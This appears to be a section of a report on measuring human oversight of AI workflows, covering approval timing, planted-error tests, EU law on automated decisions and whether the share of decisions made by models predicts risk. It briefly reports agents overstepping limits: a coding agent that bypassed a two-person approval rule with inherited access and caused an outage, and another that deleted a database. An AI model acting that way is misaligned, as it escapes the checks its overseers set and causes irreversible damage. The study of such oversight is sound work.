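A company can start testing its own approvals by measuring how long each one took, because its software probably records most of the necessary data. The time should be counted from when the reviewer opens the request, not when the workflow sends it. Otherwise an invoice left unread over a weekend would appear to have received two days of attention.

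To give the approval times a baseline, a colleague could check ten invoices properly, with the order beside each one, and time the work. If a proper check takes at least 40 seconds and the manager approves half the invoices in under five seconds, the manager can't have checked those properly. Some may be regular monthly bills that the manager recognized, so new suppliers and unusually large amounts are worth examining separately.

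Long review times are much weaker evidence, because the request may have been open behind another window. A reviewer who learns that the company measures time can also wait before clicking. Timing is therefore useful for identifying approvals made too quickly for anyone to have considered the request, but it can't establish that someone considered the others.

### Overrides and high approval rates

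The override rate is the fraction of requests that the reviewer rejects or changes. A low rate looks suspicious, but a careful reviewer will also approve nearly everything if nearly everything is sound. The approval rate depends on three quantities:

approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c)

Here d is the fraction of requests that are faulty, f is the fraction of sound requests the reviewer wrongly rejects, and c is the fraction of faulty requests the reviewer catches. If 1 percent of requests are faulty and the reviewer wrongly rejects 2 percent of the sound ones, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of the faulty requests approves 97.9 percent of all requests, and one who catches 89 percent approves 97.1 percent. Claude Code's 97 percent approval rate is consistent with either, so Anthropic needed the experiment to tell them apart.

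The approval rate becomes informative when faults are common. If 40 percent of requests were faulty, the same two reviewers would approve about 93 and 63 percent of requests. This may partly explain why Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They plainly read many of the plans. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous.

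The company needs an independent estimate of d to interpret its own override rate. An auditor could get one by checking a random sample of requests before the manager sees them. If on average 4 percent of requests contain a wrong amount or supplier, the chance that a month's 100 requests contain no such error is less than 2 percent, so a manager who approved all 100 almost certainly missed something. If the true rate is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that the month contained no errors, so approving all 100 would not be unusual.

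### What the reviewer was shown

A reviewer can't check the model's reading against a document that the screen doesn't show. Suppose a supplier bills 2,000 and the model reads 20,000. If the approval screen shows only the supplier's name and the extracted amount, the manager would have to remember what this supplier normally charges to catch the error. If the screen also shows the original scan beside the amount, anyone who compares the two can see the mistake.

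The decision record should identify the version of the approval screen, the documents it displayed, and whether the reviewer opened any linked documents. Without this, an investigator who finds a bad approval can't tell whether the reviewer was careless or the screen was badly designed, and the company may retrain the reviewer when it should have changed the screen.

A company also makes approval easier than rejection if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation and a call to the supplier. Showing a model's recommendation before the reviewer has formed a view makes agreement hard to interpret too. For a sample of cases, the company can ask the reviewer to answer before seeing the recommendation. Agreement in those cases is better evidence of the reviewer's own judgment.

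### Planted errors

The most direct check is to put requests with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Few of the public n8n templates include a step where a person approves the work, so many companies will have only a handful of approval steps to test. The errors should resemble mistakes the workflow has made, such as a misread amount, and should appear both early and late in a long session. A planted request must not take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not when it runs them.

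Small tests settle little. If the manager catches 3 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 15 percent, but an exact binomial calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 38 percent. The manager might be catching almost nothing or more than a third of the errors. The same calculation for larger tests gives:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
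| 20 | 3 | 15% | 3% to 38% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9% to 24% |
| 1,053 (Anthropic) | 143 | 13.6% | 12% to 16% |

Twenty errors are enough to rule out the possibility that a manager catches most errors, which is all some companies need to know, but they are too few to compare managers. If a second manager caught 6 of 20, the difference between the two could easily be chance, and it would be unfair to discipline the first manager over it.

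Planting more errors can distort the catch rate. The invoice workflow sends only 100 requests a month for approval, so 20 planted errors in one month would make up a sixth of the queue. A manager who keeps finding errors will probably start checking more carefully, which would raise the measured catch rate above its usual level. Planting two a month would disturb the work less, but reaching 20 would take ten months. A company with several similar approval steps can pool the results, provided it reports them as a result for the group.

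The record is more accurate if the 100 approvals stay under "person" with the test result beside them, as in "100 approvals, 3 of 20 planted errors caught". If nobody has run a test, the entry should read "100 approvals, untested". Multiplying the approvals by 15 percent and crediting the manager with 15 decisions would be a mistake, because the manager may have read every invoice and missed the subtle errors.

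### When a score is itself the decision

Under European data protection law, it also matters whether a person made a decision that affects an individual, such as refusing a loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Most supplier payments fall outside the article because they don't concern an individual.

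The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies an incentive to add a person who just clicks to approve the system's output. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines from 2017. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the guidelines require meaningful human involvement, and a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score.

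The SCHUFA judgment dealt with a human decision that might have been nominal in a different way. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU rejected that argument for scores that play a "determining role" in whether a lender grants credit.

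Much of the reasoning concerned what would happen if the score were treated only as preparation for the lender's decision. The agency would escape Article 22 and wouldn't have to explain its method under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculates the score, so the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

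The court's evidence that lenders refused nearly all low-scoring applicants amounts to an override rate. It has the weakness described above as a test of whether anyone at the bank was thinking, because a careful loan officer might also refuse nearly all of them if the scores were accurate. The court didn't need to resolve this because it was asking how strongly the lender relied on the score, not whether the reliance was sensible. A bank that wants to show that its staff make the decisions will therefore need more than their names on the refusals. Examples of staff departing from the score for good reasons would help.

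### Human review under Article 22 and Article 14

The Dutch data protection authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a draft from March of that year, was meant to help organizations work out when human intervention counts as meaningful. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance published that July requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. According to Rijo's summary of the draft in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), reviewers also need real authority to overrule the system and must use it when a case warrants it.

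These requirements match the practical checks fairly closely. A record of the reviewer's screen shows whether they had information beyond the model's inputs, and the override rate gives some idea of whether reviewers use their authority to overrule the model. Planted errors test whether they use it when they should.

The Dutch draft also draws on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

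Article 14 mainly concerns what the system makes possible, while Article 22 depends on how a particular decision was made. A lender could buy software with a clear explanation of every score and a prominent override button, then give its staff ten seconds to review each application. The software might satisfy Article 14 while the lender's decisions still counted as solely automated under Article 22. Neither article sets a minimum review time, override rate or catch rate, so a company has to choose its own standards and be ready to defend them.

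### Where the law stands

Article 22 remains in force, and the Dutch authority recently applied it to Uber. It fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision as of October 8, 2026.

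The authority considers the decisions in this case fully automated, so the case may not settle how much human review is enough. But Uber and the authority also disagree about whether people were involved at all. The authority found that software permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. In a report carried by Euronext, Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations. Records of who reviewed each account, for how long and with what information would be useful evidence for either side.

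The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the changes would replace a prohibition with a conditional permission. EU member states, negotiating in the Council, moved away from the Commission's approach. Their May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right not to be subject to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. It adds that a company relying on the exception for contracts may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

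The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the two could negotiate a final text. The existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment therefore still apply. If the May wording survives, some lenders may find it easier to automate openly under the contract exception than to pay people to click through approvals. Their human share would fall, but little oversight would be lost if those people had been approving everything.

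The United Kingdom has moved further in that direction. Rijo notes that since February 5, 2026, it has allowed significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

The timetable for Article 14 depends on a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI. In February 2026, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026) gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems outside product regulation, unless the EU agreed on that proposal first. The timetable may have changed since, so a company planning its human review around Article 14 should check the current consolidated Act for its type of system.

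## Whether the share tells you anything about risk

A company that counts its decisions correctly may still not know whether a lower model share makes its workflows safer. Malik argues that a lower share should make them safer. In the Microsoft system, when a workflow moves from an agent to a hybrid, or from a hybrid to fixed logic, every safety property Malik tracks stays the same or improves. Malik calls this safety monotonicity.

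| Property | Agent-led | Hybrid | Fixed logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Full trace | Full trace | Full trace |
| Reproducibility | About 50% | About 90% | 100% |
| Control over damage | A person approves changes | Software checks the format of each action | Engineers can verify the code before it runs |
| Compliance | Depends on a person being present | Built in | Built in |

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) supports the same conclusion, pointing out that agents acting with less human oversight have more room to misread what a user wants. Fixed logic doesn't interpret the user's wishes while it runs. The programmer may have misread them when writing the code, but a reviewer has a chance to notice the mistake before the first payment goes out.

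### Testing the argument

Reproducibility is useful to anyone investigating a bad payment, because they can run the code again and watch the mistake happen. But it doesn't make the payment correct, and it is harder to measure than the table suggests. (Malik doesn't explain where the 50 and 90 percent come from.)

In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) had two small models calculate loan losses and classify contract clauses, 100 times each, with and without code that fixed the order of the steps and the tool for each. The models got the task right in at least 97 percent of runs either way. With the code, reproducibility, meaning the fraction of runs whose whole trace matched the most common one, rose significantly in one of the four combinations of task and model, from 42 to 55 percent. It fell significantly in two, from 79 to 68 percent and from 56 to 38 percent.

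The fixed steps had worked as intended. The variation came only from the wording of the plan written before each run, where the model might write "load_document" one time and "Load Document" the next. Anyone who read the score as a measure of safety would have wrongly concluded that fixed logic made two of the workflows more dangerous.

Removing randomness from the model itself doesn't always make an agent more reliable either. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested three agents both with sampled output and with the most likely output chosen every time. Without sampling, two became more reliable and one became less reliable.

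Malik claims in the table only that auditability doesn't get worse. Code also lets an auditor read the rule itself, but that helps only if the auditor has access to it and a reason to look.

The third step, control over damage, is the most convincing. An engineer can prove that a script never pays an invoice without a matching supplier, which nobody can prove about an agent with access to the payment system. But the proof covers only what the engineer thought to specify, and it doesn't show that the supplier list is right. Replacing the agent with a script may also remove a person's approval.

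None of these properties measures harm. Malik reports a low rate of unwarranted repairs for the platform as a whole but doesn't compare converted workflows with the agents they replaced. The argument also depends on the tests that a workflow must pass before each promotion. A company that replaces a model with a rule written in ten minutes lowers its share by as much as one that waits for 50 clean runs and a code review, so anyone who sees only the share can't tell the two apart.

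### Whether a repeated error is safer than a variable one

Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. According to Information Age, the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

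Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, stops working, and claims benefits in the second half. The student truthfully reports earning nothing in those 13 fortnights, but the rule estimates $500 for each of them, and the student is told to repay benefits. The same error affects everybody with uneven earnings, including many students and people who don't work standard full-time hours, as an expert witness to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation.

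Robodebt's rule was perfectly reproducible, but the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the public was heavily criticizing the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

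Suppose a model and a rule each misread 1 percent of 1,000 invoices a month, or about 120 invoices a year. The model's errors are spread across different suppliers, while the rule misreads the same supplier's ten invoices every month, so all of its errors affect that one supplier.

The company can look for errors by making each decision twice and comparing the answers. If the model's errors are independent, both answers will be wrong on only about one invoice in 10,000, so the comparison will catch nearly all of the errors. It will never catch an error in the rule. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, also repeated decisions to test a model that decides which of an agent's actions to allow. When the model allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the instructions were usually too vague.

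If someone compares a random sample of 100 entries with the original invoices, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one error, whether the rule or the model made the entries. Once somebody finds one of the rule's errors, a single correction prevents the rest, and the company can search its records for every invoice the rule got wrong. But finding one of the model's errors gives little idea of where the others are.

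Real models are less variable than this example assumes. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, a 2026 paper on automated data work, GPT-4o failed 41 tasks on all three attempts, while no model had more than 22 tasks on which its results varied between attempts. Many model errors therefore won't show up when the decision is repeated. That is also the main disadvantage of a rule's errors, but a rule's errors are easier to trace and correct.

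A repeated error is safer if somebody checks results against outside evidence and has the power to stop the process. Otherwise it is probably more dangerous, because it can go on for years and harm the same people each time. Robodebt's critics could use simple arithmetic to show what was wrong, but that wasn't enough to stop it. Fixed rules are also not automatically transparent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

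### What a lower share does to expected loss

The cost of a workflow's errors depends on three things that the model share leaves out or combines: how many decisions of each kind it makes, how often they are wrong, and how much a wrong one costs. For decision types i, the expected loss is

L = Σ nᵢ × eᵢ × cᵢ

where n is the number of decisions, e is the error rate and c is the average cost of an error.

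Suppose a company's workflows make 10,000 decisions a month. A model makes 6,000 of them, so the model share is 60 percent. Of these, 4,000 are easy, with an error rate of 0.5 percent and a cost of 10 per error, and 2,000 are hard, with an error rate of 8 percent and a cost of 50 per error. Code makes the other 4,000 decisions throughout this example, so the calculation leaves them out. The expected monthly loss is 8,200, with 200 from the easy decisions and 8,000 from the hard ones.

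Engineers now turn the easy decisions into rules that are wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. The model share falls from 60 to 20 percent, but the loss falls only 2 percent, to 8,040. Here is how that compares with some other changes the company might make or suffer:

| Situation | Model share | Loss, easy decisions | Loss, hard decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 200 | 8,000 | 8,200 |
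| Easy decisions become good rules | 20% | 40 | 8,000 | 8,040 |
| Those rules go stale and err 5% of the time | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Hard decisions become crude rules that err 12% of the time | 40% | 200 | 12,000 | 12,200 |
| The model's error rate on hard decisions falls to 7% | 60% | 200 | 7,000 | 7,200 |

When the rules become outdated, perhaps because suppliers have changed their invoice formats, the loss rises by almost a quarter while the share stays at 20 percent. A slightly better model gives the best result in the table. It leaves the share at 60 percent but reduces the loss by six times as much as converting all 4,000 easy decisions does.

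These numbers are invented, and another company's could favor converting the easy decisions to rules. If the model made errors on 5 percent of those decisions and each error cost 100, good rules would remove most of the loss. The share falls by 40 points in either case, so the company needs the error rates and costs to tell whether the fall matters, and with those it can calculate the loss without the share.

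### Evidence on autonomy and harm

Researchers have published more about autonomy, meaning how independently an agent works, than about model share. The largest study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public interface. Claude, Anthropic's model, rated each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning how much harm could follow if something went wrong. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings in each group.

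About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, looked irreversible. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits because researchers who checked Claude's ratings found that it sometimes recorded a person's involvement where there was none.

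Most groups had low risk scores, while their autonomy scores varied widely. A few groups were high on both. These are some of the extremes:

| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
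| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. An agent that checks a server every few minutes needs no supervision and can do little harm, while one that moves sodium under close instruction can start a fire. The ratings are also rough. A score of 2.2 for unsupervised trading seems low, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also believes that many of the highest-risk actions were security tests. Most importantly, the scores estimate possible harm, and the study didn't check whether any occurred.

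Trumpler and colleagues did compare autonomy with an outcome, though the outcome was cost in a simulation. The two rates in Trumpler and colleagues' autonomy score are the initiative rate, IR, which is the fraction of tasks that the agent created for itself, and the consultation rate, CR, which is the fraction on which it asked somebody else. The score is

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

where the weights add up to 1. If an agent creates 15 of its 20 tasks and asks about four of them, IR is 0.75 and CR is 0.2. With equal weights, its score is 0.775.

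The researchers tested the score on the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each order stock without knowing what customers will want. Holding a unit for a week costs €1, and failing to deliver one costs €2. Language models ran all four companies for ten simulated weeks. In each of 240 runs, the researchers told one company's agent to act at one of five levels of independence and kept the others at the middle level.

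| Company | Average cost | Change in cost if the score rose by 0.1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€20 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€21 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€6 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€7 | 0.018 |

More autonomy went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies further from the customer face more uncertainty and benefit more from initiative. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The four companies were tested separately, and none of the p-values is below 0.0125, the threshold under a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

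The simulated user also approved every request, so asking for help could never have stopped a bad order. The experiment therefore measured how often agents ask, not whether the answers help. The researchers conclude that autonomy describes how an organization distributes its decisions and shouldn't be read as a measure of performance.

Neither study tests the model share. Every action in Anthropic's sample was a tool call by a model, with none of the surrounding decisions made by code. In the beer game, a model placed the orders in all 240 runs, whatever its autonomy score.

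### Incident records and a closer experiment

Incident records appear to show a much stronger relationship. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) collected 487 public reports of events involving AI agents and similar systems. Among the 336 in which a generative system had acted, real harm occurred in 8 percent of cases for assistants, 8 percent for systems whose actions a person had to approve, 24 percent for partly autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones.

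This does not show a sevenfold increase in risk, because the registry mixes real accidents and attacks with weaknesses that researchers found before anybody was hurt. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 accidents and attacks involved real harm, compared with five of the 285 research findings. The fully autonomous group contains 33 accidents and attacks, and the approval group contains two. The percentages therefore largely reflect how each kind of event became public, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They add that nobody knows how many systems of each kind were running without incident.

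Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 at both low and high autonomy. The damage differed in how far it spread and whether anybody could stop or undo it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted that it loved a journalist, he could close the window, but Replit's coding agent had already deleted a founder's database when the founder found out. These differences are a better reason to worry about autonomy than the registry's percentages, but they concern the severity of failures more than their likelihood.

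Studies differ on where failures begin. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed agent runs back to their first error and found that 42 percent began with a bad decision and another 26 percent with something the agent had made up. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) examined 1,196 failures that developers had discussed on GitHub. These were concentrated in carrying out actions, and many involved tools, outside services and infrastructure. A developer is more likely to report a crashed tool than a poor judgment, so the GitHub figures probably understate the model's part. Still, a workflow can fail in many ways that removing the model wouldn't prevent.

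No published study appears to have measured model share across a set of workflows and compared it with later incidents. The closest is *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026), an experiment in which models translated old COBOL programs into Python. In one version, code fixed the order of the tools, the tests and the retries, while in the other the model decided all of this. Both versions used the same models, prompts, tools and programs.

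| Model | Who controls the steps | Average accuracy | Runs that passed every test | Accuracy in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 94.3% |
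| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 93.4% |

Giving control to code must have lowered the model share, though Lwin and Kumar didn't calculate the share. Accuracy rose by half a point or less, and the worst runs improved by less than one point, but fewer runs produced a program that passed every test. A bank that rejects any program that fails a test would have done slightly better with the model in control, while a bank that worries about how bad the worst translations are would have done slightly better with code.

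Code also used far fewer tokens, a stronger reason to prefer it here than either difference in quality. The experiment covers one kind of task with good automatic tests, and stronger models have since replaced the three it tested. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lower share reliably means a safer workflow.

### The remaining decisions are the hardest

Companies usually convert easy decisions first, so the decisions left with the model become more dangerous on average. In the expected-loss example, each model decision had an expected loss of 1.37 before the conversion and 4.00 after it. Someone who assumed the remaining 20 percent were like the original 60 percent would underestimate the expected loss per decision by almost two-thirds.

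The remaining decisions may also be the hardest to check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that agents work best where a program can verify the result, as in software, and struggle where only a qualified person can, as in law. Engineers can often turn a decision that a program can verify into a rule. People may also watch the difficult work less closely. In Anthropic's sample, a person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex.

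The usual reply is that conversion lets people concentrate on the decisions the model still makes. Suppose the company has experts check 500 model decisions a month, chosen at random, and correct any errors. Their checks would prevent an expected loss of about 680 if the model makes all 6,000 decisions, compared with 2,000 if it makes only the 2,000 hard ones.

This is a real benefit, but the company could have gotten it without converting anything, by aiming all 500 checks at the hard decisions from the start. To do that, it needed a list of which decisions were hard, and making that list is part of measuring the share.

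### Permissions and reversibility

Two workflows can have the same model share but very different powers. A model might make one decision in five in each, but one workflow drafts replies for a person to send and the other can delete customer accounts. Permissions also matter because an agent with broad access can take actions that are not in the design and that nobody expected.

Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case at Amazon. A coding agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A share calculated from the planned decision points would have been the same for Kiro with access only to a test system, where the mistake would have caused little harm.

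Weighting each decision in the share by its consequences helps with the decisions a company has listed, but the company can't weight a decision that nobody anticipated. Restricting what the agent can do limits the risk from both kinds of decision. It may also be quicker than converting decisions to code, and it doesn't change the model share.

### What happens when the share becomes a target

If managers have to halve the model share, they will look for the easiest way to do it. Some ways are plainly misleading, such as moving a model call into a tool and labeling the tool "rule", or adding coded checks that almost never fail. An auditor can catch most of this by using a fixed list of decision points and inspecting the tools.

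The more serious problem is that an honest manager who labels every decision correctly would make poor choices too. Converting the 4,000 easy decisions in the example to rules lowers the share by 40 points and saves 160. Improving the model's hard decisions saves 1,000 but doesn't lower the share, so the manager gets no credit for it. A manager who still needs another 20 points might replace the model on those hard decisions with rules that are wrong 12 percent of the time. The company would then hit its target but increase its losses by half.

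Scores can also improve because the software records something different. Dhage later required the models to write their plans in a fixed format, and the software logged a standard version of each plan instead of the model's own words. Reproducibility rose to 100 percent in three of the four combinations and 98 percent in the fourth. Checking the plans also seems to have helped the models get slightly more tasks right, but much of the rise in reproducibility came from the software no longer recording differences in wording. Dhage explains this openly, but a company reporting to its board might not mention it or even notice it.

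People can game any measure, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. But a target for expected loss, measured by independent checks, at least rewards managers for reducing losses when they don't cheat. A target for model share doesn't, so companies shouldn't set one as a safety goal. A target for model spending is fine if spending is the concern.

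### Uses that survive

The share is still worth recording, partly because a large change in either direction is a reason to investigate. If a workflow's share falls by 15 points in a month, somebody should find out which decisions moved, who reviewed the new rules and whether a person's approval was dropped. The change may be harmless, but without the record the company would have had no reason to check.

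The list of decisions used to calculate the share is also useful for planning tests. Decisions made by a model need to be tested with repeated and reworded inputs, because the answer may change from one run to the next. Rules need to be tested with unusual inputs and compared regularly with current data, because they may no longer be correct.

Perhaps the most useful signal is a rise in the share of decisions that fall back to the model. Many workflows try a rule first and call a model only when no rule fits, as the vendor-matching tool does for names it can't find. If the model goes from matching 400 invoices a month to 600, its share of the whole workflow rises only from 33.8 to 36.6 percent. But its share of vendor-matching decisions rises from 40 to 60 percent, which suggests that the list of names is out of date. An engineer can fix the list before the extra model decisions cause trouble.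 This doesn't work for a rule like Robodebt's, which always produces an answer and so never passes a case on.

The share could also help determine how reliable a workflow needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should meet a higher standard of reliability as they become more autonomous. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but not if its output takes effect immediately. On this view, a high share of unreviewed model decisions is a reason to demand better evidence of reliability, but is not itself evidence of how reliable the workflow is.

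### Measures to report beside it

A risk report that includes the share should also include measures of what can go wrong:

| Measure | How to get it | What the share would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for each kind of decision | Check a random sample against original documents | Stale rules and improving models |
| Worst plausible loss | Find the most one bad decision could cost before anyone could stop it | Rare disasters |
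| Permissions | List everything the workflow's accounts can do, including what it normally never does | Damage outside the planned decisions |
| Reversibility | Count the actions nobody can undo, and time how long the others take to undo | Mistakes that are permanent |
| Consistency and robustness | Repeat decisions with identical, reworded and faulty inputs | Answers that depend on luck or phrasing |
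| Catch rate | Plant errors in the approval queue | Approvals that nobody thinks about |

Rabanser and colleagues offer formulas for several of these. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, they score its consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A company should therefore never report consistency without the error rate.

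They define safety as

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1 percent. If the minor violation is a badly formatted refund and the severe one exposes customers' data, almost nobody would consider the two equally safe. The researchers also report the two parts separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare, serious failures. The same applies to expected loss, which should sit next to the worst plausible loss and never replace it.

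Counting approvals alone can also misrepresent how much oversight people provide. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. A company should count interruptions along with approvals, and check whether the people watching can stop an action in time.

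### A test an organization could run

A company with a few dozen workflows could find out whether the share predicts incidents in its own operations. It would need about a year of records and should decide in advance what counts as an incident, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or an outage of more than ten minutes.

1. Each month, record every workflow's model share, number of decisions, value at stake, permissions, and fraction of cases unlike any it has handled before.
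2. Record incidents and their cost. Also check a random sample of decisions from every workflow, using the same method for all of them.
3. Use each month's share to predict the following month's incidents.
4. Make the predictions again without the share, and see which set is more accurate on months that the analyst held back.

The random checks in the second step avoid the problem in Kumar and colleagues' registry, where events became known in different ways in different groups. A customer who receives nonsense from a model will probably complain, but a supplier underpaid by 1 percent because of a rule may not. If the company counts only reported incidents, workflows with more model judgment could look worse just because their errors are easier to see.

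Managers may switch off the model after a serious incident, leaving that month with a low share. Comparing shares and incidents within the same month could then make a low share look dangerous. Using each month's share to predict the next month's incidents also avoids this mistake.

A standard way to make the adjustment is a regression for counts:

expected incidents = decisions × exp(a + b × share + c × stakes + d × unfamiliar cases)

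Multiplying by the number of decisions accounts for volume. If b is close to zero, the share adds almost nothing once the company knows the stakes and how unfamiliar the cases are. If b is 0.7, a workflow with a share ten percentage points higher than another's would have about 7 percent more expected incidents per decision. Permissions and other measures can go into the formula in the same way.

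Unfamiliar cases need their own term because they can raise both the share and the number of incidents. In a system like Malik's, where new kinds of fault go to an agent first, agents would have more failures than code even if they handled each fault as well as possible. The share would then predict incidents and might be a useful warning, but replacing the agents with code would make matters worse.

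The small number of incidents will probably limit what the company can learn. With 40 workflows and one incident per workflow every ten months, it would see about 48 incidents a year. If half of all decisions came from workflows with a high share and half from those with a low share, the incident rate in one group would have to be nearly 1.8 times the rate in the other to be distinguishable from chance. The formula above needs even more data because it makes several adjustments. The random checks help because they find small errors far more often than serious incidents occur. Several companies could also pool their records if they agreed on how to count.

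The company needs an experiment to learn whether lowering the share reduces losses. Suppose 20 workflows are ready for conversion. The company could convert ten at random now and the other ten six months later, and compare errors and costs in the meantime, using the same checks on both groups. Waiting would add little delay, since few engineering teams can convert 20 workflows at once anyway. The company should keep checking the converted workflows after the six months, because rules probably work best when they are new.

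Before starting, the company should write down what result would make it stop using the share as a risk measure. A reasonable rule is to drop the share from the risk report if, after a year, it doesn't improve predictions for the months held back. Engineers could still use it to plan conversions and track model costs.
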